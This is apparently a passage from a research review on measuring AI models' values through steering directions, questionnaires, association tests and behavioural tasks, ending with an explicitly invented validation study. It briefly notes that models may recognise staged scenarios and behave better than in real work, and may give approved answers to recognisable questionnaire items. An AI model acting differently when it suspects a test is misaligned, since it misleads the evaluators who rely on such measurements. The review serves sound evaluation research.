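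The order of the options could also explain the flips. In 129 of the 141 scenarios where a word check could identify the secular or emancipative option, that option came second. The direction could therefore mean "pick the second option" almost as easily as "question authority". A small pilot study found no substantial effect of order on the models' choices, but a model whose choice doesn't depend on order may still represent that choice by position. Building the direction from scenarios presented in both orders would separate the two meanings.

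In three of the four models, the push worked about as well at the embedding layer as at later ones, which is also suspicious. At that layer, the model has not yet combined the words of the scenario, so it can hardly represent which option is obedient. The researchers had set aside as controls 40 scenarios on which the models agreed, but did not collect hidden states for them.

Even a model's choices can depend on the role it is given, so they don't show a single preference. Across the 20 models in the main experiment, the models chose the secular or emancipative option 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour, but 57% of the time when acting as agents themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed little between roles, while a-vibe's score on the religious contrast moved by half the scale.

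### Good for reading, poor for steering

If steering with a value direction has no effect, we might conclude that the model doesn't use the value. But the best direction for detecting a concept is often not the best one for changing the output. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied this with a family of directions:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ, scaled to length 1

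Δμ is the difference between the average hidden states of two groups of texts, such as true and false answers. Σ measures how much the hidden states vary within each group. A large λ gives almost exactly Δμ, while a small λ gives less weight to entries that vary a lot within a group, because those entries are unreliable for telling the groups apart.

Suppose Δμ is (3, 1), and the variance within each group is 36 for the first entry and 1 for the second. The best direction for reading is about (0.08, 1.00), which gives almost no weight to the noisy first entry. This direction separates the groups by 1.12 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for Δμ. But if the model's behaviour depends on movement along Δμ, a push in the reading direction has only 39% of the effect of an equal push along Δμ.

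Sadeghi and Becker found something similar in three models. The best probes ranked a random text with the concept above one without it 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the plain difference. For truthfulness, though, steering with the best probe's direction had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the plain difference. They adjusted the pushes to disturb unrelated text equally, so the plain difference's larger effect didn't come from greater disruption. For positive and negative sentiment, the two directions steered about equally well. Neither concept is a moral value, but the value studies use both kinds of direction. Yu and colleagues steered with plain differences, while Reblitz-Richardson trained probes.

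The effect of steering also depends on the text. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, showed that for a small push v,

change in P ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

P is the total probability of the tokens that express the concept. Jv is how much the push changes the score of each possible next token, and r is 1 for the concept's tokens and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation give more weight to more probable tokens. For the push to raise P, it has to affect the output, the concept has to have a real chance of appearing, and the push has to raise the scores of the concept's tokens more than those of other tokens.

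Because r is always 0 or 1, σ(r) is √(P(1 − P)). This is 0.5 when P is 50%, about 0.1 when P is 1%, and 0.01 when P is 0.01%. So a push towards obedience could have 50 times as much effect in a sentence where "obey" has a 50% chance of appearing as in a recipe where it has a 0.01% chance, even if the other two factors are the same.

In tests with 50 concepts and four models, a low value of the first factor reduced the effect by 84%, and a low value of the second reduced it by 95%. When the third factor was low, steering towards a concept could make that concept less probable. The best direction for promoting a concept also varied from text to text. A direction that was ideal for one text kept at most 40% of its match with the concept in another text.

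A hidden state can contain information that later layers have not yet turned into output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) studied simple facts and patterns, such as capitals and number sequences, in Gemma-2-2B. At layer 15, a flexible probe gave the right answer more than 70% of the time for each of the five kinds of question. But applying the model's own final step, which turns hidden states into words, never gave the right answer at that layer. Steering there had no effect either, though it worked in later layers. A study that steered only at the middle layer could therefore wrongly conclude that a value has no effect on the model's output.

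### Moving a direction from one model to another

Separately trained models, like word embeddings trained separately on different decades, have no reason to share coordinates, so a direction from one may not work in another even if both represent obedience in the same way. Didenko and colleagues compared the directions of three models whose hidden states have the same number of entries. Five of the six cosines were between −0.03 and 0.03, about what we would expect from random directions. These low cosines are evidence of a real difference only if the models descend from the same base model and so began with the same coordinates.

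To compare models of different sizes, the researchers reduced each hidden state to 59 numbers and aligned the results with the Procrustes method. After alignment, five of the six cosines were between 0.44 and 0.78. They warn that the method can create false agreement with so few texts. This can happen because a rotation in 59 dimensions has 1,711 adjustable angles, while 60 scenarios per contrast give only 3,540 numbers to fit, or about two per angle. By comparison, aligning 50,000 word vectors of 300 numbers each gives more than 300 numbers per angle.

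They also added one model's direction to the other model. In Qwen3-8B, T-lite's direction for the religious contrast flipped all nine choices on which the two models disagreed, although it was almost at right angles to Qwen3's own direction. Qwen3's direction flipped only one of nine in T-lite. Either Qwen3 has several directions that can change these choices, or adding almost any large vector will change them. Testing random directions of the same length would help to tell which.

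Sadeghi and Becker's comparison is more careful. They fitted a map between each pair of models on 12,800 neutral texts, without using any examples of the concept. Unlike a rotation, the map can stretch the hidden states, so reading and steering directions need different rules:

steering: d_B = M_AB d_A

reading: w_B = (M_BA)ᵀ w_A

M_AB turns model A's hidden states into model B's, and M_BA does the reverse. Suppose B's first entry is always twice A's and the second is the same. A push of (1, 1) in A then corresponds to (2, 1) in B, but a probe that adds A's two entries needs weights of (0.5, 1) to get the same sum from B's. Pushes and probes therefore follow different conversion rules. The two rules give the same result when the map is a pure rotation, so historians who align decades with rotations don't have to choose between them.

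A reading direction from another model kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the model's own direction. A steering direction from another model kept 44% to 93% of the effect, and did worse than the reading direction in 11 of 12 comparisons. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds the researchers had set in advance. The maps between the models fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, which may explain some of the loss in steering.

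If the pattern holds, models are more alike in how they recognise a concept than in what would change their output. That would make sense if recognition depends mostly on the text models share. It would also mean that finding the same readable value in ten models is weak evidence that all ten act on it.

### What post-training changes

Post-training changes what a model does, but not necessarily what it can recognise. To track changes in what models do, Bhatia and colleagues wrote 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, based on what people in 75 countries had asked chatbots. At regular points during training, each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers supported, opposed or were neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92%.

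Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers early. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on WildChat, the share of neutral answers on immigration was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. The answers moved toward the most common stance in the training data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

The researchers describe the later effect of preference optimisation as minimal, though it varies by topic and method. In one comparison, it raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27, not far below the 0.38 change from fine-tuning. They think the effect is usually small because the better and worse responses in standard datasets differ more in style than in opinion.

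To test this, they made 9,453 pairs of responses, one supporting a position and the other opposing it, and trained the Llama model to prefer the supportive ones using three common methods. Support on immigration rose by 0.53 with direct preference optimisation (DPO), by 0.15 with a simpler variant and not at all with proximal policy optimisation, which penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Training on the same preferences can therefore produce quite different stances, depending on the method.

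Representations seem to change less. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* compared base, assistant and safety-filter versions of the same model and found similar patterns across their layers. Yu and colleagues found larger changes, which went in different directions in different model families. Neither study measured opinions on immigration, so the comparison with Bhatia and colleagues is loose.

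*The Value Axis* (2026) studied models' choices together with a direction in their hidden states. This direction, the axis, gives higher scores to correct code than to corrupted code, and steering along it changes how confident a model sounds. After the researchers used DPO to make models prefer particular words, those words scored higher on the axis, even though the training had not targeted it. The increase appeared only where the model was writing, not where it was reading the user's message, and raising an option's score in the user's message didn't make the model choose it more often. Gilg and colleagues did change choices by steering the tokens of the tasks in a prompt, so their direction and the value axis can't be interchangeable, though both supposedly represent what a model values.

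Some of a base model's preferences survive post-training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models, which are separate models that developers build from existing language models to score answers during preference optimisation. The researchers gave ten reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score of every possible one-word answer. Those built on Llama ranked words about achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. In one pair trained by the same developer on the same comparisons, the Llama version gave its top scores to forms of "freedom" and the Gemma version to forms of "love".

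The base models' word probabilities showed the same difference. It also persisted when the researchers trained new reward models on identical data. The preference may well have come from the text or methods each company used in initial training, but it now affects which answers the reward model scores highly.

The researchers also asked for the worst thing ever, which helps to separate a preference from a habit of ranking certain words highly. The pattern reversed for achievement and relationships, as a real preference should, but not for authority. The Llama reward models ranked words about authority higher than the Gemma ones did, both as the greatest thing and as the worst.

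## What can play the part of the survey when the subject is a model?

The Llama reward models' scores for words about authority can't show whether the models favour authority, so we need separate evidence. Researchers checked word embeddings against surveys of people, but such surveys are the wrong standard for a model's own values. A model whose scores match American opinion may just represent that opinion well. Researchers have instead given models questionnaires, tested their word associations and observed their choices in realistic tasks.

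### Giving models questionnaires

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models three questionnaires that psychologists use with people: one on sexism, one on racism towards Black Americans, and one on how much a person cares about each of the five moral foundations. When the researchers reworded the items without changing their meaning, most models were about as consistent as people. Reversing the order of the answer options reduced consistency much more. Qwen 2.5 7B then gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism items, and Llama 3.1 8B to 28% of the racism items.

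A common remedy is to ask with the options in both orders and average the answers, but this can hide the problem. Suppose a model always picks the first option on a five-point scale. It scores 1 in one order and 5 in the other, and the average of 3 looks like a moderate opinion, although the model's answers had nothing to do with the statement. It helps to report both the average and how often the two orders give the same answer.

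Even small technical choices can change the result. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, put 206 questions from the World Values Survey to models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. They read the answers from the probability of the option's letter, from the probability of the whole answer, and from text that the model wrote. With all three methods, the results changed when the researchers changed the prompt or the options, though larger models were more stable. Some models treat "A" with a space before it as a different token from "A" without one, and reading the wrong token could change more than half of a model's answers.

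Even if a model's answers were stable, they would still have to predict its behaviour. Jung and colleagues paired each questionnaire with a task. Models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to people who said they were white or Black, and gave advice on moral dilemmas. The questionnaire scores correlated weakly or negatively with behaviour in the tasks. Models that scored as less sexist or racist tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but praised a female candidate's "warm and generous spirit", the kind of description that can hurt women who apply for senior jobs.

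Shen and colleagues tested whether models' general values matched their opinions about particular actions. They had GPT-4-turbo write everyday scenarios, such as whether to take in elderly parents, with two possible actions for each. The correlations between the models' survey answers and their ratings of the actions were mostly only 0.1 to 0.3. The models rated the actions without taking them, so even two kinds of stated opinion agreed poorly.

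Jung and colleagues did find some support for the questionnaires. The scores correlated with each other roughly as they do in people, with a correlation of 0.47 between sexism and racism. But with 17 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant on the usual two-sided test, and several of the models came from the same families.

### When a model can tell what an item measures

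Both people and language models can guess that the item "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature" is about being agreeable. To study how much this matters, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave eight open models a long and a short questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values, and a long and a short one on personality.

For comparison, they used 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how closely each reply matched their own thinking and filled in the short questionnaires. If people who valued tradition tended to identify with a reply, the researchers labelled it as expressing tradition. They then measured the probability each model assigned to each reply. The table shows how well the methods agreed in ranking a model's values or personality traits.

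| Comparison | Values | Personality |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaires | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Long questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Short questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The two questionnaires agreed well with each other but poorly with the replies. In all eight models, power ranked higher in the reply probabilities than in the long questionnaire, and hedonism ranked lower.

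The models were good at recognising what a questionnaire item measured. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.69 and 0.83 on the four questionnaires, but only 0.09 on the realistic requests and replies. To test whether this recognition made their answers more consistent, the researchers rewrote the items to be less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". In the long personality questionnaire, the trait an item measured explained 49% of the variation in the models' answers before the rewriting and 24% after. For values, the figure fell from 53% to 43%, but this drop was less certain.

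Post-training may strengthen the effect. In four pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training raised the share of variation explained by the value being measured from 42% to 61%. On the less obvious items, the share stayed at 45%. Four pairs are too few for a significant result, but the pattern is what we would expect if post-training taught models to give approved answers to questions they recognise.

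Noise in the reply probabilities could also explain why the questionnaires and replies matched poorly. A reply's probability depends on its length and wording as well as the value it expresses. Replies with the same label scored no more alike than random groups of replies, so the measure may be too noisy to correlate well with anything. Song and colleagues still found the mismatch after adjusting for length. People's ratings of the same replies did show a pattern by value, so the labels carry some information. The study is good evidence against relying on questionnaires, but it doesn't establish what values the models would express in replies they wrote themselves.

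### The case for questionnaires

Other researchers have found that models' answers to questionnaires are far from random. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, seven questionnaires in Chinese and English, and repeated each test five times. A classifier could identify which model had taken a test from the answers alone 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

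This shows that the answers are repeatable, but not that they measure values. A person's handwriting is also consistent enough to identify them, but it doesn't show whether they respect authority. The researchers say that someone still needs to test whether the profiles predict behaviour. Their method may also have hidden some refusals. If a model refused or gave an unusable answer, the program asked again, up to five times in total, and kept the first usable answer. Even so, 13% of the items went unanswered, and the figure for DeepSeek-V3.2 was 38%.

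Two other studies tested validity as well as consistency. Jung and colleagues report that Serapio-García and colleagues found a personality test both reliable and valid for 8 of 18 models. Serapio-García's team created their "sample" of respondents by having each model play many characters, so the result may depend on the characters.

Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (*Teaching Values to Machines*, 2026) prompted seven models to imagine being someone who strongly holds a particular value, such as power or tradition. Psychologists have found that some values tend to go together in people and others conflict, and the models' answers reproduced this pattern well. The relationships between values and behaviour also resembled those in human studies, with an average correlation of 0.59. But the researchers measured most of the behaviour with more questionnaires, and the values came from the prompt. The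 study is therefore better evidence that models have learned how values fit together in people than that they hold values themselves.

Song and colleagues also told models to answer as, say, a young or a right-wing person. The models' questionnaire answers shifted in roughly the same direction as those of real people in these groups, but the reply probabilities did not.

### Indirect tests

Psychologists developed the Implicit Association Test partly because people may hide their attitudes or be unaware of them. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted the idea for chatbots whose hidden states are not public. The model gets a shuffled list of words, half about careers and half about family, and has to write either "Ben" or "Julia" next to each. The score is

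score = share of career words paired with Ben + share of family words paired with Julia − 1

The score runs from −1 to 1. If a model pairs five of seven career words with Ben and three of seven family words with Julia, the score is 5/7 + 3/7 − 1, or 0.14. Bai and colleagues found that models could pass direct tests of social bias and still show bias on this test. They tested 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found significant bias in the expected direction for 15.

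The score partly measures how consistently a model applies a preference, however slight, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean a strong association. Suppose a model gives "Ben" a probability of 51% for every career word and "Julia" 51% for every family word. If it always writes the more probable name, it scores 1, the highest possible.

The link with decisions is also less certain than it looks. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reported that the word test was more closely related to models' decisions than an embedding score was. The bias appeared mainly when a model had to choose between two people, not when it judged one person alone. But the researchers put the word test and the decision in the same prompt to calculate the correlation, so whichever answer came first could have influenced the other.

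In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test on the 15 stereotypes, with and without letting models reason before answering. The table shows the average scores.

| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini | 0.519 | 0.491 |
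| Llama | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Reasoning greatly reduced the bias in GPT and Claude but hardly changed it in Gemini and Llama. The Claude row compares the same model with reasoning switched on and off, but the GPT row compares two models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference there.

Apsel and Jones then tried words with no connection to social groups. "Cause", for example, is neutral but often appears near bad things, as in "cause damage". Reasoning did not reduce these associations. If it weakened associations learned from text in general, it should have reduced these as well as the stereotypes. More likely, reasoning lets some models detect a stereotype and avoid it. The largest reduction was for the stereotype linking Black people with guilt, which is easy to recognise as offensive.

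If so, even an indirect test depends on whether the model can tell what the test is about. The score with reasoning is more relevant to a product that reasons before it answers, and the score without reasoning to one that doesn't, so neither column is the model's "true" bias. *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (2024) adds that fine-tuning mainly changes how models respond to the kinds of prompt used in training. A researcher who tries enough unusual prompts can therefore easily find a large effect, but it may be a poor guide to the model's behavior in ordinary use.

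### Do associations predict decisions?

Researchers faced a similar problem with word embeddings. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant et al., 2021) compared bias scores from embeddings with bias in programs that used those embeddings, across hundreds of trained models. It found no reliable correlation that held across settings, as Abdullah X recounts in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026). An engineer could lower an embedding's bias score without making the program that used it any fairer.

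That result may not apply directly to today's language models. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) points out that the early studies used static embeddings and tasks such as working out whom a pronoun refers to. Later studies of language models have had mixed results. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) suggests that some found no link because they measured bias differently inside the model and in its output. Using the same measure for both, it found that biases in a base model can carry over to tasks.

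Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025) make the best case for internal scores in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*. They built directions for concepts such as "doctor", "male" and "female" from a model's hidden states, and measured how much closer "doctor" was to one gender than to the other. This score is similar to the one WEAT gives a single word. They compared the results with four measures of bias in the output of three models.

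| Measure of bias in output | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1-Diff | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| EOD | 0.14 | 0.89 | −0.94 |
| I.F. | 0.43 | 0.77 | −0.71 |
| G.F. | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

Some of these correlations are very high, but for Llama they range from almost perfect agreement to almost perfect disagreement. The sample was probably only six pairs of scores, because all twelve figures are multiples of 1/35, which is what a rank correlation between six pairs produces. With six pairs, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant. Both the high figures and the −0.94 are therefore weak evidence about whether the method works.

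Abdullah X's own study tested associations and decisions separately in eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. It used Chilean surnames, some of them typical of the country's elite. The study measured associations by asking each model to divide 100 points among possible levels of status for a person's university or school. It measured decisions by asking each model to score applicants for jobs, university places, research fellowships and legal aid. The applications were identical except for the name.

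Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more points for high status than it gave common ones, but its decisions hardly differed between the two groups. In five of the eight models, any effect on decisions was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Across the models, the strength of the association correlated only weakly with the effect on decisions (0.20, p = 0.63).

Gemini's result is good evidence that a model can have a strong association without acting on it. The correlation is less informative because nearly all the decision effects are close to zero, so most of the variation between models is noise, which no score could predict. The applications also contained clear evidence about each person, and in the main test the models were told how to weigh it. Surnames might matter more when a model has little other information.

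### What can go wrong with behavioural tests

Choices in realistic tasks are still the best standard for most purposes. If we want to know whether a model will carry out a manager's fraudulent order, watching it handle such orders is more direct than asking about its respect for authority. A questionnaire or a value direction is useful mainly if it predicts such choices, especially in untested situations.

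A behavioural measure still has to capture what its name says. Jung and colleagues measured sexism in reference letters by counting words from five lists. One list, of stereotypically feminine words, includes "warm" and "caring", but also "her" and "him". It doesn't include "his". Suppose two 100-word letters contain exactly the same praise, with two words from the list in each. The woman's letter also uses "her" six times, while the man's uses "him" twice and "his" four times. The program counts eight feminine words in her letter and four in his, so the ratio of the odds is

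(8/92) / (4/96) ≈ 2.1

A ratio of 1 would mean no stereotyping. If the other four lists give exactly 1, the average is still about 1.2, even though the letters treat the two candidates identically. The effect would be larger for models that use more pronouns, so it could change how the models rank. The weak correlation between the sexism questionnaire and the letters may partly come from how the letters are scored.

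A control can also show that an effect has an unexpected cause. In Abdullah X's study, Qwen 3.7 Max scored applicants with elite surnames 2.7 points lower than applicants with no name. It also scored applicants with common and rare surnames lower, by 3.3 and 5.8 points, so showing any name seems to have lowered the score. Without the common and rare surnames for comparison, the result would have looked like bias against the elite.

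Models may recognise staged scenarios too, and then behave better than they would in real work or play the part the scenario seems to call for. The versions of Milgram's experiment are especially vulnerable to this. It is encouraging that Song and colleagues' models could rarely identify which value a realistic request and reply measured, but a model could still suspect a test without identifying the value. Ordinary-looking tasks with few dramatic details reduce this risk, although researchers can't be sure they have removed it.

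Finally, results from one task may not hold for others. A model that defers to a manager about a report may not defer to a doctor about a dose. A claim about deference in general would need evidence from several kinds of task.

### Checking one value direction

Researchers often rely on a single kind of check. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) reviews 50 cases in which social scientists used language models as measuring tools, usually to label text. Of the 42 cases with any reported evidence of validity, 28 had only one kind. The invented study below checks a direction for deference to authority in several ways.

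The researchers post-train 60 copies of one small open base model on different mixtures of ordinary chat data. Because the copies share a base model, one direction should roughly fit them all. The researchers build it from workplace stories in which an employee follows a superior's order or questions it. Each choice turns out well in half the stories, so that the direction doesn't simply separate good outcomes from bad ones. They use 20 copies to choose the layer and the other 40 for the test.

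All three measures compare a superior with an equal:

1. **Internal score.** The copy reads the same work request from a manager and from a colleague. The score is the average position along the direction at the end of the manager's requests minus the average for the colleague's.
2. **Questionnaire.** The copy rates statements about following a manager's wishes and matching statements about a colleague's. The researchers use both option orders and two wordings, and start a new conversation for each item.
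3. **Behaviour.** The copy works through office tasks in which someone asks for something questionable, such as leaving a known error in a report. The score is the share of the manager's requests that it carries out minus the share of the colleague's.

The researchers read the hidden states before asking any questions, because questions can change those states. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were during conversations, and compared the ratings with probe scores. Asking for a rating moved the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and asking about the length of the last reply moved it just as much. The ratings were weakly related to the probe's score before the question and more strongly related to its score afterwards.

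The colleague's requests are there to separate deference from general obedience, as the neutral wording did in the hospital study. Here are two of the copies:

| | Manager's requests carried out | Colleague's requests carried out | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 46% | 34% | 12 points |
| Copy B | 80% | 79% | 1 point |

Copy B is more likely to do something harmful for a manager, but it is almost as likely to do it for anyone else, so Copy A is the more deferential of the two.

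Using more tasks makes measured deference more precise. If each percentage for copy A came from 100 separate requests, chance would typically shift the 12-point difference by about 7 points. With 400 requests, the shift would be about 3.4 points. If the copies' true deference has a standard deviation of 5 points, then by the formula used for the survey comparisons, even a perfect internal score would correlate with measured deference at only about 0.59 with 100 requests and 0.82 with 400.

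The researchers then correlate the internal score with the other measures across the 40 copies. A correlation has to reach about 0.31 to be significant. The table shows three possible results.

| Correlation of the internal score with | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Deference in tasks | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Obedience to colleagues | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

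In the first result, the direction predicts how the copies describe themselves but not what they do. A researcher who had used only the questionnaire would have called the direction valid. In the second, the direction predicts deference in the tasks but not obedience in general, so it would be useful even though it hardly matches the questionnaire results. Researchers could then use steering to test whether the direction helps cause the deference. In the third, the direction mostly measures willingness to do what anyone asks, so it needs a different name.

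If all the correlations are close to zero, the researchers should first check how much the copies differ. Ordinary chat data might leave them all about equally deferential, just as the Chilean surnames left most models' decisions almost unchanged. In that case, the researchers would have to repeat the study with copies that differ more before concluding that the direction had failed.
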